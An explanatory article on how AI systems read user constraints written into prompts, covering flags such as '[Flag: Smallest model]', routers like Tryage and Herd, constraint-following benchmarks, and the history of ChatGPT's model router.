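# User constraints written into the prompt: how systems read them and how well language models obey them

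## What a constraint written into a prompt is, and what can read it

An in-prompt constraint is a preference or limit that a user writes into a prompt to an AI system, separate from the task itself. *Tryage* (Hari and Thomson, 2023) gives the example "The capital of California is [blank] [Flag: Smallest model]" to illustrate a system that picks one model from a library for each prompt. The task is to fill in the blank with "Sacramento". The user adds the flag to request the smallest model, which doesn't change the correct answer.

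Unlike flags, most constraints have no fixed, marked form, and users often put them in the middle of a sentence. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected constraints from real chat conversations and had to distinguish them from tasks. They define a task as telling the model to provide information or do something, and a constraint as limiting how the model produces its output. In their example, a user wants "a formal email of 300 words" to a boss who schedules too many meetings. Writing the email is the task, and the formal tone and the 300 words are two constraints. The distinction is less clear for content. When the same user later wants the email to include some suggestions in a bullet-point list, the example counts the suggestions as part of the task and the bullet points as a constraint, though one could argue that both are constraints. Requests that combine tasks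 and constraints are common. The test set in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024), made up of real users' instructions, averages 3.5 constraints per instruction.

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The prompt is the text the model receives before it begins to predict. Only part of it comes from the user. The company running a service usually puts a system prompt first, with standing instructions about role, tone and rules. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the programming tool Claude Code sends the user's message, the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any files in use together as one request.

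A setting is sent separately from the prompt text. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes a menu next to the send button where the user chooses the Claude model, its effort level and whether it uses thinking. Programmers who connect to the models directly can set the effort level in a field of the request, according to Anthropic. Some requirements can be given either as a setting or in the prompt. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) wanted program code returned in the JSON data format. They put that requirement in the prompt and deliberately left the interface's response-format field unused, so that the model had to handle the format and the programming problem together.

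### What a constraint governs

Hari and Thomson list model size, recency, security, verbosity and readability as goals a user might have, but these goals concern different things. The model's size and recency concern which model answers. A request for recent sources, or for an answer that ignores everything after a certain date, concerns what the answer draws on. Verbosity and readability concern how the answer is written.

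Research on instruction following mostly studies how the answer looks. Canaverde and colleagues sort their constraints into linguistic guidelines, style rules, format specifications and number limitations. *MulDimIF* (2025) uses the categories content, format, language and length, and *ConInstruct* (2025) has finer ones for tone, sentence structure and readability. None of these schemes has a category for "use a smaller model", because the researchers in such studies pick the model before sending it the prompt.

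A model cannot change its own size, which is the number of its parameters (the values adjusted in training). By the time it processes the words "Smallest model", the model has already been chosen. A model with a tool for calling other models could pass the job on, but only because the software that supplies the tool allows it. A request about size therefore works only if something other than the answering model reads it.

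Either a router or a chat model could act on a request about the form of the answer. Hari and Thomson's scheme can score each model in the library for verbosity, so a router could in principle satisfy a request for brevity by choosing a terse model, while a chat model can simply write less. "Recent" is ambiguous in a more troublesome way, because a user who types "[Flag: Most recent]" might want either a recently released model or an answer based on recent documents.

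### Four ways the text can take effect

Ordinary software can find a flag and act on it before the text reaches any model. In the image generator Midjourney, according to its *Parameter List*, users type a description and then add codes such as "--ar 2:3" for the shape of the picture or "--version" to switch to another version of the model. The codes must go at the end, after a space and without punctuation, and one of the list's malformed examples differs from a correct line only by a trailing comma. If no program checks for the flag, or if the program fails to recognise it, the characters may stay in the prompt and reach the model as ordinary text.

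Users can find it hard to tell whether the model or the program running it is responding to a phrase in a prompt. Willison (2025), in *Claude Code*, quoted documentation that tied the phrases "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink" to increasing thinking budgets, the amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers. The phrases are plain English, and Willison wondered whether Claude itself or the Claude Code program responded to them. If only the program recognises a phrase, that phrase loses its special effect when the same model runs in a different product.

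A router can also take the constraint into account. *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, 2026) defines a router as a component that receives text and decides which candidate in a pool should process it next. Typically it estimates how well each model would do and weighs that against the cost. A flag influences this calculation only if something converts its words into a number, which Hari and Thomson set by hand in their test. Without a router, the default model answers. A router with no rule for flags analyses "[Flag: Smallest model]" like any other text, and the flag could accidentally shift its estimate of the prompt. The flag then goes on to the answering model, which cannot change its own size.

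Developers can instead train a model to respond to control codes, which are short markers placed in front of training texts that share some property. The model learns to write differently after each marker, so no separate program has to interpret it. The marker is an unfamiliar string to a model that wasn't trained on it. Such a model may still infer the intended meaning if the marker consists of readable words, but an arbitrary symbol gives little indication of its meaning.

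Most constraints that people type depend on the remaining route, in which the model reads them as ordinary instructions. Chat models are trained to follow instructions, so "answer in 50 words" usually has some effect, though nothing outside the model enforces it. A model without that training treats the sentence as more text to continue. The models in Hari and Thomson's test were a still simpler kind that fills in missing words, and a written request for brevity would not have worked as an instruction. A present-day chat model can interpret "[Flag: Smallest model]" and might give a shorter or plainer answer, guessing that the user wants one. It might even write that a small model is responding, though the same parameters would have produced that sentence.

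### Hard limits and soft preferences

"At most 50 words" is a hard limit: an answer of 50 words meets it and an answer of 51 does not. "Prefer smaller" is a soft preference, which the system has to weigh against something else, usually quality. Varangot-Reille and colleagues give the two ideas a mathematical form. Let *s*(*q*, *M*) be the score that model *M* should reach on query *q*, and *C*(*q*, *M*) the cost of using it. A router under a hard limit chooses the model with the highest *s* among those whose cost is no greater than a budget *B*. A router with a soft preference chooses the model with the highest value of

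*s*(*q*, *M*) − λ*C*(*q*, *M*),

where λ sets how much cost matters. (Their version of this second rule keeps the budget as well, so a system can apply both.)

Suppose a library holds three models with 1, 4 and 20 billion parameters, and expected scores of 0.70, 0.82 and 0.88. A hard limit of 5 billion parameters selects the middle model. Under the soft rule, with size counted in billions, the choice depends on λ. The largest model wins at 0.001, the middle one at 0.01, and the smallest at 0.05, so "prefer smaller" doesn't determine a choice until somebody sets λ. A hard limit, on the other hand, may leave no candidate. If the limit is half a billion parameters, the router must either refuse or break the rule. Taken literally, the flag in the California example is an extreme hard requirement, because it selects the 1-billion model however badly that model performs.

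A model may break a limit even when the prompt states it strictly. *OctoBench* (2026) reports a small test in which the system prompt set a limit of 300 words while the user pressed for as much detail as possible. Gemini 3 Pro kept to the limit in 67% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 50% and MiniMax-M2 in none. The round percentages suggest only a handful of cases per model, so the ranking deserves little trust, but a limit enforced by a program would have held every time. *OctoBench* accordingly calls the word limit a "soft constraint". Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the terms differently in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, where hard constraints concern form, such as length and keywords, and soft ones concern meaning and organisation, such as style or method.

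### Measuring whether a constraint worked

Compliance is the share of cases in which the output satisfies the stated constraint. A short program can check a word limit, but a request for a readable answer needs a judge, now often another language model. The verdict depends somewhat on the judge. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping one judge for another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of models. Some requests can't be checked from the text at all. The instructions for writing test items in *EIFBENCH* (2025) rule out "Please respond within 5 seconds after reading" because nobody could assess compliance. A request for the smallest model can't be checked from the text either, because the word "Sacramento" looks the same whichever model wrote it, and only the operator's records can show which one did. A soft preference has no pass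 mark, so a tester has to compare runs with and without it and see whether, say, the average size of the chosen model falls.

Joint compliance is the share of outputs that satisfy all of several constraints. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) score each constraint 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For each prompt, the product of these scores is the joint result, and their mean is the share of constraints met. An answer that meets two constraints out of three therefore gets 0 on the joint measure and 0.67 on the other. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it meets all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In *SciMIF*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that on chemistry questions GPT-5.2 satisfied 73% of the constraints in an average prompt, but every constraint in only 46% of prompts.

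Task accuracy is the share of cases in which the system does the underlying job correctly, whatever becomes of the constraint. Researchers have to count it separately. Take 100 factual questions, each with the added words "answer in at most 50 words", and these invented results:

| | Question answered correctly | Question answered wrongly | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Limit met | 45 | 30 | 75 |
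| Limit broken | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Compliance is 75% and task accuracy is 65%, but a user could accept only 45% of the answers as they stand, because the rest break a constraint, get the task wrong, or both. This share has to be measured separately, since the same two totals could produce anything from 40% to 65%. Compliance alone is also easy to inflate, because a system that returned an empty page every time would score 100% on the word limit without answering anything.

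Shen and colleagues sorted several recent models' answers to scientific questions by whether they were correct and whether they followed the constraints, and found all four combinations. For every model they examined, fewer than 30% of the answers were both correct and compliant. Around 20% were correct but broke at least one constraint, and for several models more than 30% followed the constraints but got the science wrong. A single score would have merged these two failures, which need different fixes.

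The table cannot show whether the word limit caused any of the wrong answers. A fall in task accuracy caused by adding a constraint is called interference, and measuring it requires a second run without the constraint. If the same system answered 72 of the 100 questions correctly without the limit, the interference would be 7 percentage points. Fu and colleagues made this comparison on mathematics problems and found that Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% without constraints and 64.3% with them. That is a loss of about 7 percentage points, or about 10% of its original accuracy. Published figures may use either form.

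Some constraints make a task inherently harder, such as a length limit too short for the necessary working. Qi and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by keeping only tasks that a model had already solved and deriving the added constraints from its own successful answer. The model had therefore shown that it could solve the task and meet the constraints together. GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 90.9% on a standard test of compliance, solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks it had solved before. Some of the shortfall may not be due to interference, since a model that solves a task once can fail on a second attempt even without added constraints.

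## Choosing a model by flag: the Tryage router

When Hari and Thomson designed Tryage, the router behind the California example, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 models. Many specialised in one field, such as patents or clinical notes, and users had trouble telling which one suited a given text.

### Predicted loss plus penalties

Tryage chooses a model for a prompt by predicting each model's results. Running all the models and comparing their results would be surer, but it would take far more computation than running the largest one alone. The router is BERT-small, a compact version of BERT, the language model Google released in 2018. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) lists BERT-small at 29.1 million parameters, compared with 110.1 million for the standard "base" version.

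Models of the BERT family learn by filling in gaps in text. The training procedure in *BERT* (2018) hides 15% of the tokens, and the model has to predict them from the text on either side. The loss, which measures the model's error, is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the hidden token, so it is 0 only when that probability is 100%. A probability of 74% gives a loss of about 0.30, and a probability of 58% gives a loss of about 0.55.

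Hari and Thomson trained the router, a BERT-small model, on a set of texts and each library model's loss on them, so that it could predict the losses from the text alone. Recording every model's result on every possible query would be impractical, so the router has to generalise to texts it has never seen.

The user's wishes enter at the next step, as penalties. Tryage chooses the model

argmin over *i* of [ *R*(*z*, *M*ᵢ) + Σⱼ λⱼ*C*ⱼ(*M*ᵢ) ].

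Here *z* is the prompt, *M*ᵢ is the *i*-th model in the library, and *R*(*z*, *M*ᵢ) is the loss the router predicts for that model on that prompt. Each *j* is a goal, such as small size or recency. The penalty *C*ⱼ(*M*ᵢ) measures how far the model falls short of goal *j*, and λⱼ is the goal's weight, where 0 means the goal is ignored. Σⱼ adds up the weighted penalties, and "argmin" picks the model with the lowest total of predicted loss and penalties. This is the soft preference from the previous section with its signs reversed, because the router predicts a loss, which should be low, rather than a score, which should be high.

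Only the first term depends on the prompt. A model's size and release date stay the same whatever the user asks, so an operator can calculate those penalties once, when the model joins the library. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) gives the rule some theoretical support. It proves that routing by estimated losses is a "plug-in" version of an optimal rule, which means it replaces the true expected losses with estimates. How well the router chooses therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are.

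### The size penalty

Size was the only goal that Hari and Thomson tested. They divided the number of parameters in each model by the number in the largest model of the library:

*C*(*M*ᵢ) = |*W*ᵢ| / max |*W*|,

where |*W*ᵢ| is the parameter count of model *i* and max |*W*| that of the largest. The largest model therefore has a penalty of 1, and a model a tenth as large has a penalty of 0.1.

In an invented example, a library has three models with relative sizes of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.04, and the router predicts losses of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.55 for them on some prompt. The table gives the totals for three values of λ, with the lowest in each column in bold.

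| Model | Relative size | Predicted loss | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large | 1.0 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.400 | 1.30 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | **0.390** | 0.66 |
| Small | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.554 | **0.59** |

When λ, the weight on size, is zero, the router selects the large model. It switches to the medium model at a λ of about 0.086 and to the small one at about 0.73. λ is roughly the extra loss a user will accept in return for moving from the largest model to one of negligible size. The switching points also depend on how easy the prompt is. If an easier prompt had predicted losses of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 for the large, medium and small models, the router would already select the small model at a λ of 0.1.

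A weighted sum rules out some sensible compromises. A fourth model in the first example, with a relative size of 0.6 and a predicted loss of 0.34, would be smaller than the large model and more accurate than the medium one, but no value of λ would give it the lowest total. With a hard limit of 0.6 on relative size, the router would choose it.

The same weight can also have different effects in different libraries, because the penalty depends on the size of the largest model. If the operator added a model twice as large as the current largest, every existing penalty would halve. At a λ of 0.1, the original large model would then total 0.35 and the medium one 0.375, so the prompt would no longer go to the medium model, although neither the prompt nor the user's preference had changed. The router would also need retraining before it could predict the new model's loss. Varangot-Reille and colleagues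 consider this need to retrain or adapt the system for each new option a significant drawback of the routing methods they surveyed.

Parameter count is also only a rough guide to how fast a model runs. Turc and colleagues timed 24 BERT models of different shapes on Google's own chips. A model with twelve narrow layers and 6.4 million parameters ran 11 times as fast as BERT-large, while one with two wider layers and 22.8 million parameters ran 14 times as fast. A user who asked for the smaller of these two models to get a quick answer would get the slower one.

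### "Smallest model" taken literally

Tryage follows "Smallest model" exactly only if λ is so large that no difference in predicted loss can outweigh a difference in size. In the invented three-model library, the small and medium models differ by 0.26 in relative size. If predicted losses never differ by more than 1, Tryage chooses the small model for every prompt when λ is above about 3.85 (1 divided by 0.26).

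At that point the choice no longer depends on the prompt, so a program could save the time spent running the router by looking up the smallest model in a list. By Turc and colleagues' timings, BERT-small takes about nine times as long to process a text as BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters. If the library included a model that small, running the router to choose it would take longer than running the model itself.

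Many people who ask for the smallest model probably mean the smallest one that can still do the job. That request combines a hard limit on loss with a preference about size, so which model satisfies it depends on the prompt. With a ceiling of 0.40 on predicted loss, the first example goes to the medium model, and the easier prompt with losses of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 goes to the small one. Tryage's formula has no such ceiling, but other routers have used one. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe a system by Sakota and colleagues (2024) that could choose the least expensive model above a performance threshold. The system roughly matched the best model's accuracy at about 62% lower cost.

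### What the experiments measured

Hari and Thomson tested Tryage on a library of 11 models. The library included RoBERTa, a general-purpose relative of BERT, and specialists such as ClinicalBERT, PatentBERT and CodeBERT. The task was to predict hidden words in texts from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that includes web pages, program code, patents and medical abstracts.

The router identified the best model for a text in 50.9% of cases according to the paper's abstract, or 50.8% according to its body. GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, did so in 23.6%. Gorilla, a language model trained to write code for calling other models, scored 10.8%, little better than the 9% or so expected from random guessing among 11 models. It named a model from the supplied list only half the time. Hari and Thomson scored GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gorilla generously, accepting any sign of the right model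 in the output, even if the output also pointed to other models. But the router had a large advantage on this question because it had been trained on the recorded losses of these same 11 models.

The meaning of the 50.8% depends on what counts as the best model, and Varangot-Reille and colleagues found no explicit criteria for that in the paper. If the best model is the one with the lowest loss, the measure counts every other choice as equally wrong. In the invented example, sending the prompt to the medium model (0.36) instead of the large one (0.30) would be as much an error as sending it to the small one (0.55). Picking the best model has remained difficult. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods on a pool of 33 models and reports that most of them perform about equally well and far worse than a perfect router.

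Accuracy on the hidden words is a better guide to what a user would gain. Compared with RoBERTa alone, Tryage improved this accuracy by 17.9% on program code from GitHub, by 12.3% on a collection of books, by 10% on mathematics problems and by about 5% on patent texts. The router sent 98.5% of the patent texts to the patent model, as expected, but it sent 98% of the mathematics problems to a model for the programming language C++. Few people would have guessed the second choice from the models' names, so the router seems to have learned something from the losses that a list of descriptions would not have supplied.

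Hari and Thomson raised the size penalty's weight, λ, from 0 to 16 and recorded the whole system's accuracy and the models it chose. Most texts went to large models at low values of λ, to a mixture of sizes at intermediate values, and to small models at high values. Plotting accuracy against size gives what they call a Pareto front, a curve along which a user can't get a smaller average model without losing accuracy. At one point on the curve, a 5% fall in accuracy saved over 50% of compute. Even at a λ of 16, the router may not choose the smallest model. If the two smallest models in a library differ by only 0.01 in relative size, the router still ranks the larger one ahead whenever its predicted loss is more than 0.16 lower.

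The 50% saving is probably in model size, because the curve plots accuracy against "effective model size". In their later work, Hari and Thomson define this as the average size of the chosen models, weighted by how many texts each one receives. This average leaves out the router, which runs on every text. By Turc and colleagues' timings, BERT-small takes about 17% as long as BERT-base, so with a library of models around the size of BERT-base, the router would use up a noticeable part of the saving. The router would hardly matter beside a present-day model with billions of parameters.

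### What was left untested

Hari and Thomson present flags as the way for users to add constraints to a prompt, but their experiment didn't use any. They set λ by hand and wrote that "future releases" could tie it to a natural language prompt. The results therefore show that a size penalty can shift the choice of model with a modest loss of accuracy, but not that a system can read "[Flag: Smallest model]" and act on it.

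A working version would need a component that finds the flag, recognises which goal it concerns and chooses a weight. Any large enough weight will do for "Smallest model", but "Prefer smaller" doesn't specify how large the weight should be. Few users know how much extra loss they would accept, so they can hardly supply the number. Operators have a similar problem, according to *PROTEUS* (Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru, 2026), because routers make them tune parameters in advance and guess what accuracy will result. Some later designs keep the preference separate from the prompt. *R2-Router* (2026) takes λ as a second input beside the query. In *LLM Routing as Reasoning* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026), the router is a language model that receives a sentence such as "I want a cheaper model" separately from the prompt.

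The other goals on Hari and Thomson's list remained proposals. Recency could be measured by a model's release date. Measuring verbosity and readability requires samples of a model's writing, but the models in this test only filled in hidden words. Security would first need a definition, since it could mean that a model runs on the user's own machine or that it resists malicious prompts. The formula adds the penalties together, so anyone combining goals has to decide how much a year of age should count relative to, say, a tenth of the largest model's size.

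It is also unclear what should happen to the flag once the router has used it. In describing their experiments, Hari and Thomson mention no step that removes it before the chosen model sees the prompt, and they didn't need one because they set λ by hand. In real use, leaving the flag in could affect both the router and the chosen model. The router also reads the prompt, and if it was trained on texts without flags, the extra words could alter its predictions for no good reason. They could also lead the chosen model to make mistakes. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) found that the large version of BERT completes "Birds can" with "fly", but with "talk" if the prompt begins with "Talk?". Unrelated words did less damage, though they still caused some wrong answers, and "smallest model" in a sentence about California is closer to that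 case.

Deleting the flag from the prompt isn't always right either. A program that strips out everything that looks like a flag would damage a prompt that asks a model to proofread a manual about flags. A request for brevity might be more useful left in the prompt, where the chosen model could follow it too.

### Herd: a limit set by the pool

Hari and Thomson's next system, *Herd* (Hari, Liu and Thomson, 2023), handled size differently. Its pool consisted of open models that would fit on a cluster of eight graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The models had roughly 7, 15, 30 or 70 billion parameters, and some were quantized, meaning they stored each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The router, this time BERT-medium, chose the model it expected to answer best, without penalizing size.

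They trained this router on 12,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Its results were comparable to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an effective model size 2.5 times smaller. That ratio relies on outside reports of GPT-3.5 Turbo's size, since the exact figure is unknown. When GPT-3.5 Turbo got a question wrong, at least one model in the pool had the right answer 69.3% of the time, and the router found such a model 40% of the time. The 69.3% is barely above chance, since four models guessing independently at random on four-option questions would include a right answer about 68% of the time. The router's 40% is better than the 25% expected from a single random guess.

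Herd sets a hard limit on memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up 35, which is less than a 30-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits. Tryage's penalty counts parameters and would give both versions of the larger model the same score, so the two systems could rank the same models differently by size. Herd also differs from Tryage in that its operator fixes the limit by choosing the pool before any prompt arrives, and users cannot tighten it by typing a flag.

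## Whether other systems pick the model a user asks for

Hari and Thomson left out the part of Tryage that would turn a user's words into a choice of model. A language model could do this, since it can read both the request and the documentation of the available models. OpenAI tried a trained router that took account of phrases such as "think hard about this". Several research routers avoid having to interpret the user's words by taking the preference as a number.

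### Choosing from a written limit

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model of the same name, trained to find a suitable AI model for a request. The team started from LLaMA-7B, an open model by Meta, and collected 1,645 entries from three public libraries of models. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each entry, and Gorilla learned to answer a request with the line of code that calls the right model. Requests could be as vague as a wish to track animals at the zoo. Gorilla's 10.8% in Hari and Thomson's test is weak evidence about its skill at matching models to requests, because there it had to say which model would best fill the gaps in a text.

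Users often set limits when they ask for a model. Patil and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with fewer than 10 million parameters and at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They wanted Gorilla to respect limits on size, but the test they reported covered only minimum accuracy. If a user asks for at least 80% on ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 meets the limit with 84.2%, while MobileNetV2 falls short with 71.88%.

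The test used only Torch Hub models whose documentation states an accuracy. The language models answered either without any added document or with one in the prompt. BM25, a search method that matches words, picked the document in one condition, and GPT-Index, a search tool based on an OpenAI language model, picked it in another. In the last condition, the researchers supplied the correct document. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the chosen model met the accuracy limit.

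| Language model | No document | Document found by BM25 | Document found by GPT-Index | Correct document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gorilla | 47.88 | 30.28 | 26.76 | 67.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.66 | 33.80 | 33.09 | 69.01 |
| GPT-4 | 43.66 | 29.57 | 29.57 | 59.15 |
| Claude | 17.25 | 29.57 | 31.69 | 69.71 |
| LLaMA | 0 | 6.33 | 3.52 | 17.60 |

Without a document, even the best of the five met the limit less than half the time. Most of them could find a model for the task more often than that. GPT-3.5 wrote a correct call for 73.94% of the requests and invented a model that the library didn't contain for 19.01%, but it met the limit for only 43.66%. The gap of about 30 percentage points comes from the limit itself. A model working from memory has to recall the published accuracy of each candidate, which is hard with dozens of similar image classifiers.

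Ordinary search made the results worse for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gorilla. Both search tools returned only the document that best matched the request, so the language model had no alternatives to compare. If that document described a classifier with 72% accuracy, the language model probably couldn't meet a request for 80%. Claude improved because it had the most to gain from seeing the name of a real model. The share of cases in which it invented one fell from 67.25% without a document to about 16% with either search tool.

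In the last column, the language model is given the correct document, which amounts to giving it the answer. Patil and colleagues describe this condition partly as help for users who already know which model they want. The stronger models' scores of 59% to 70% therefore measure whether a language model uses an answer it has been given. They are an upper bound on what better search could have achieved with these models, all of which are now more than three years old.

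An accuracy minimum is also easier to meet alone than together with a size limit. A system that always picked the most accurate classifier in the library would meet every accuracy minimum that any classifier could meet, however large and slow its choice. A request for the "smallest model" depends on size instead, and the example with 10 million parameters and 70% accuracy restricts both. The reported scores don't show how well any of the five would have handled that combination.

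A short program could handle this request if the models' accuracies and sizes were in a table. It would keep the image classifiers with at least 70% accuracy and fewer than 10 million parameters, then sort them by size. The language model would only have to translate the request into those three conditions, and the user could check the translation before anything ran.

### Limits on what an agent may use

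By 2026, language models commonly worked as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps and calling tools such as search functions. These tools can include other models. A user might write "use a cheaper model for the sub-tasks" or "call the large model at most twice", and the agent would have to follow that instruction while it worked.

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of a similar form on a benchmark of 200 tasks, with an average of about nine tools each. Qwen3-32B, an open model, first produced a correct solution to every task, and the researchers' software then added limits consistent with that solution. A task entered the benchmark only after two graduate students in a row found no contradictions in it. The prompts average more than 4,700 tokens and seven types of constraint.

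Three of the twelve types limit the number of exchanges between the model and its environment, the total number of tool calls, or the number of calls to particular tools. Other types concern the order of calls, the tools and inputs available, and the form of the final answer. A program checks every step and reports any violation to the model, which can then try again. It also enforces some of the limits by ignoring calls beyond the total and making a tool unavailable once it reaches its own limit.

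With thinking switched on, GPT-5.2 solved 18.17% of tasks without a violation, the highest rate of any model tested. Counting tasks where the model broke a limit and then corrected itself, GPT-5.2 solved 24.50% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.17%. Claude broke more limits but repaired 65.36% of its violations, the highest share of the nine models. OpenAI's o3 repaired 18.57%. Both solve rates also require a correct answer, so a low score may partly reflect hard questions. But every model broke at least one limit in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83%.

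Among the resource limits, the models most often broke those on the number of tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards models for eventually succeeding through trial and error. More thinking did not reliably help. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 followed limits on particular tools better but exceeded the overall limit more often, perhaps because it explored more.

CCTU includes no constraint on which model an agent may use, so its scores can't be read as success rates for "use a cheaper model". "Call the large model at most twice" closely resembles its caps on particular tools. The nine models may find it easier to choose the cheaper of two models for every sub-task, because that doesn't require a running count and they made fewer mistakes about which tools were available than about resources. An operator who needs certainty can remove the expensive model from the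 agent's list of tools, which works however the prompt is worded.

### "Think hard about this" in ChatGPT

The largest trial of a router that responds to a user's words took place in ChatGPT, where OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a system of two main models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, took the harder ones. The GPT-5 system card, which describes the system's abilities and risks, lists four factors the router used to choose between them: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and "explicit intent", such as a user writing "think hard about this" in the prompt.

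The phrase was a soft preference with an unknown weight. A user who added it to a simple question might still have got the fast model, and a difficult question might have gone to the reasoning model without it. When describing the router, OpenAI did not say how often the phrase changed the choice. Users who typed it were also requesting a more expensive model, the opposite of "[Flag: Smallest model]", and OpenAI gave no example of a user requesting the cheaper one.

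Measuring the effect would require runs with and without the phrase, and OpenAI's records of which model answered. Outsiders would have to infer the model from the delay or from the thinking shown on screen, and neither is reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which describes a later version from mid-2026, says the interface may show no thinking when the router sends a request to the reasoning model and the reasoning is brief. The length of the answer is also unreliable evidence, because the fast model also receives "think hard about this" and may respond by writing more.

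According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said soon after GPT-5 launched that the share of users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. Before GPT-5, people had to find a reasoning model in a menu, and few did. The increases cover every reason for reaching a reasoning model, including manual selection, so they can't show how much the typed phrase contributed.

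OpenAI restored some manual control within a week. From 12 August 2025, users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). If they chose "Fast" or "Thinking", the router didn't need to interpret the prompt. In September, paying users could also control the reasoning model's thinking time.

On 11 December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice".

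WIRED reported other reasons for the change, according to The Decoder. A source familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them when the technology improved. The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models costs OpenAI money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* also describes the change as a way to save money, and predicts that many free users will never check which model they are using.

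None of these reasons concerns the router's ability to recognise a request. It may have recognised "think hard about this" and still sent more of the other questions to a slow model than OpenAI wanted. The withdrawal is better evidence that an operator can stop honouring a preference that works only through its router, and that the user can keep typing the phrase without noticing any change.

### How ChatGPT's model choice works now

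Automatic switching lasted longer for people on more expensive plans. In the mid-2026 version, OpenAI still let Instant pass a complex request to the reasoning model, and users could turn this off. These switches did not count towards a user's limit on manually selected Thinking, so someone close to that limit had a reason to let the router choose, and perhaps to add a phrase that might influence its choice.

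OpenAI withdrew the feature from Plus and Pro, its individual plans above Go, on 14 September 2026. In October, its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" or "think deeply" would not switch it to a different thinking level. The page no longer included that sentence in early December, but OpenAI still directs Plus and Pro users to the model picker to choose how much ChatGPT thinks.

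The rules for organisations have been somewhat different. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, Instant no longer moves to a higher level by itself in those accounts, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing. Smaller firms on the Business plan kept a form of automatic reasoning into the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this reasoning, which may use up a member's reasoning allowance even while Instant remains selected.

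Changing the thinking level now usually doesn't change the model. In GPT-5, writing "think hard about this" could move a prompt from one model to another. In the GPT-6 version of Chat, every level from Instant to Extra High uses GPT-6 Sol, and only Pro uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users have a Think button for harder questions, but The Decoder points out that it only lets the same small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reason for longer.

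A small model is harder to choose from the menu. OpenAI doesn't let people select Luna, the fastest and cheapest member of the GPT-5.6 family, in standard ChatGPT conversations, though free users get it by default. Paying users can find it in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, or in Work, which carries out longer tasks, and developers can request it through the API. A Plus subscriber who wants the smallest model for a quick question in Chat can't get it from the menu or by asking for it in the prompt.

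The menu has an entry for recency, "Latest", which follows OpenAI's releases. In accounts with the newer picker, it means GPT-6.2 for the levels from Instant to Extra High. A user who selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stays on that model when a new one is released. Both entries plainly refer to the model's release, so they avoid the ambiguity of "[Flag: Most recent]".

ChatGPT doesn't always use the model a user picks from the menu. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the medium level. Workspace administrators can block models, and when OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro, it kept the right to switch models for safety. These exceptions have stated conditions, but nobody outside OpenAI knew when the GPT-5 router would act on a phrase in the prompt.

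### Preferences given as numbers

Research routers more often take the preference as an input separate from the prompt. BARP, a router from 2025, receives the prompt and a preference vector, which contains one weight for performance and one for cost, and picks a model. An operator could send the same prompt to the same trained router with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for a customer who wants the best answer, or 0.3 and 0.7 for one who wants to save money.

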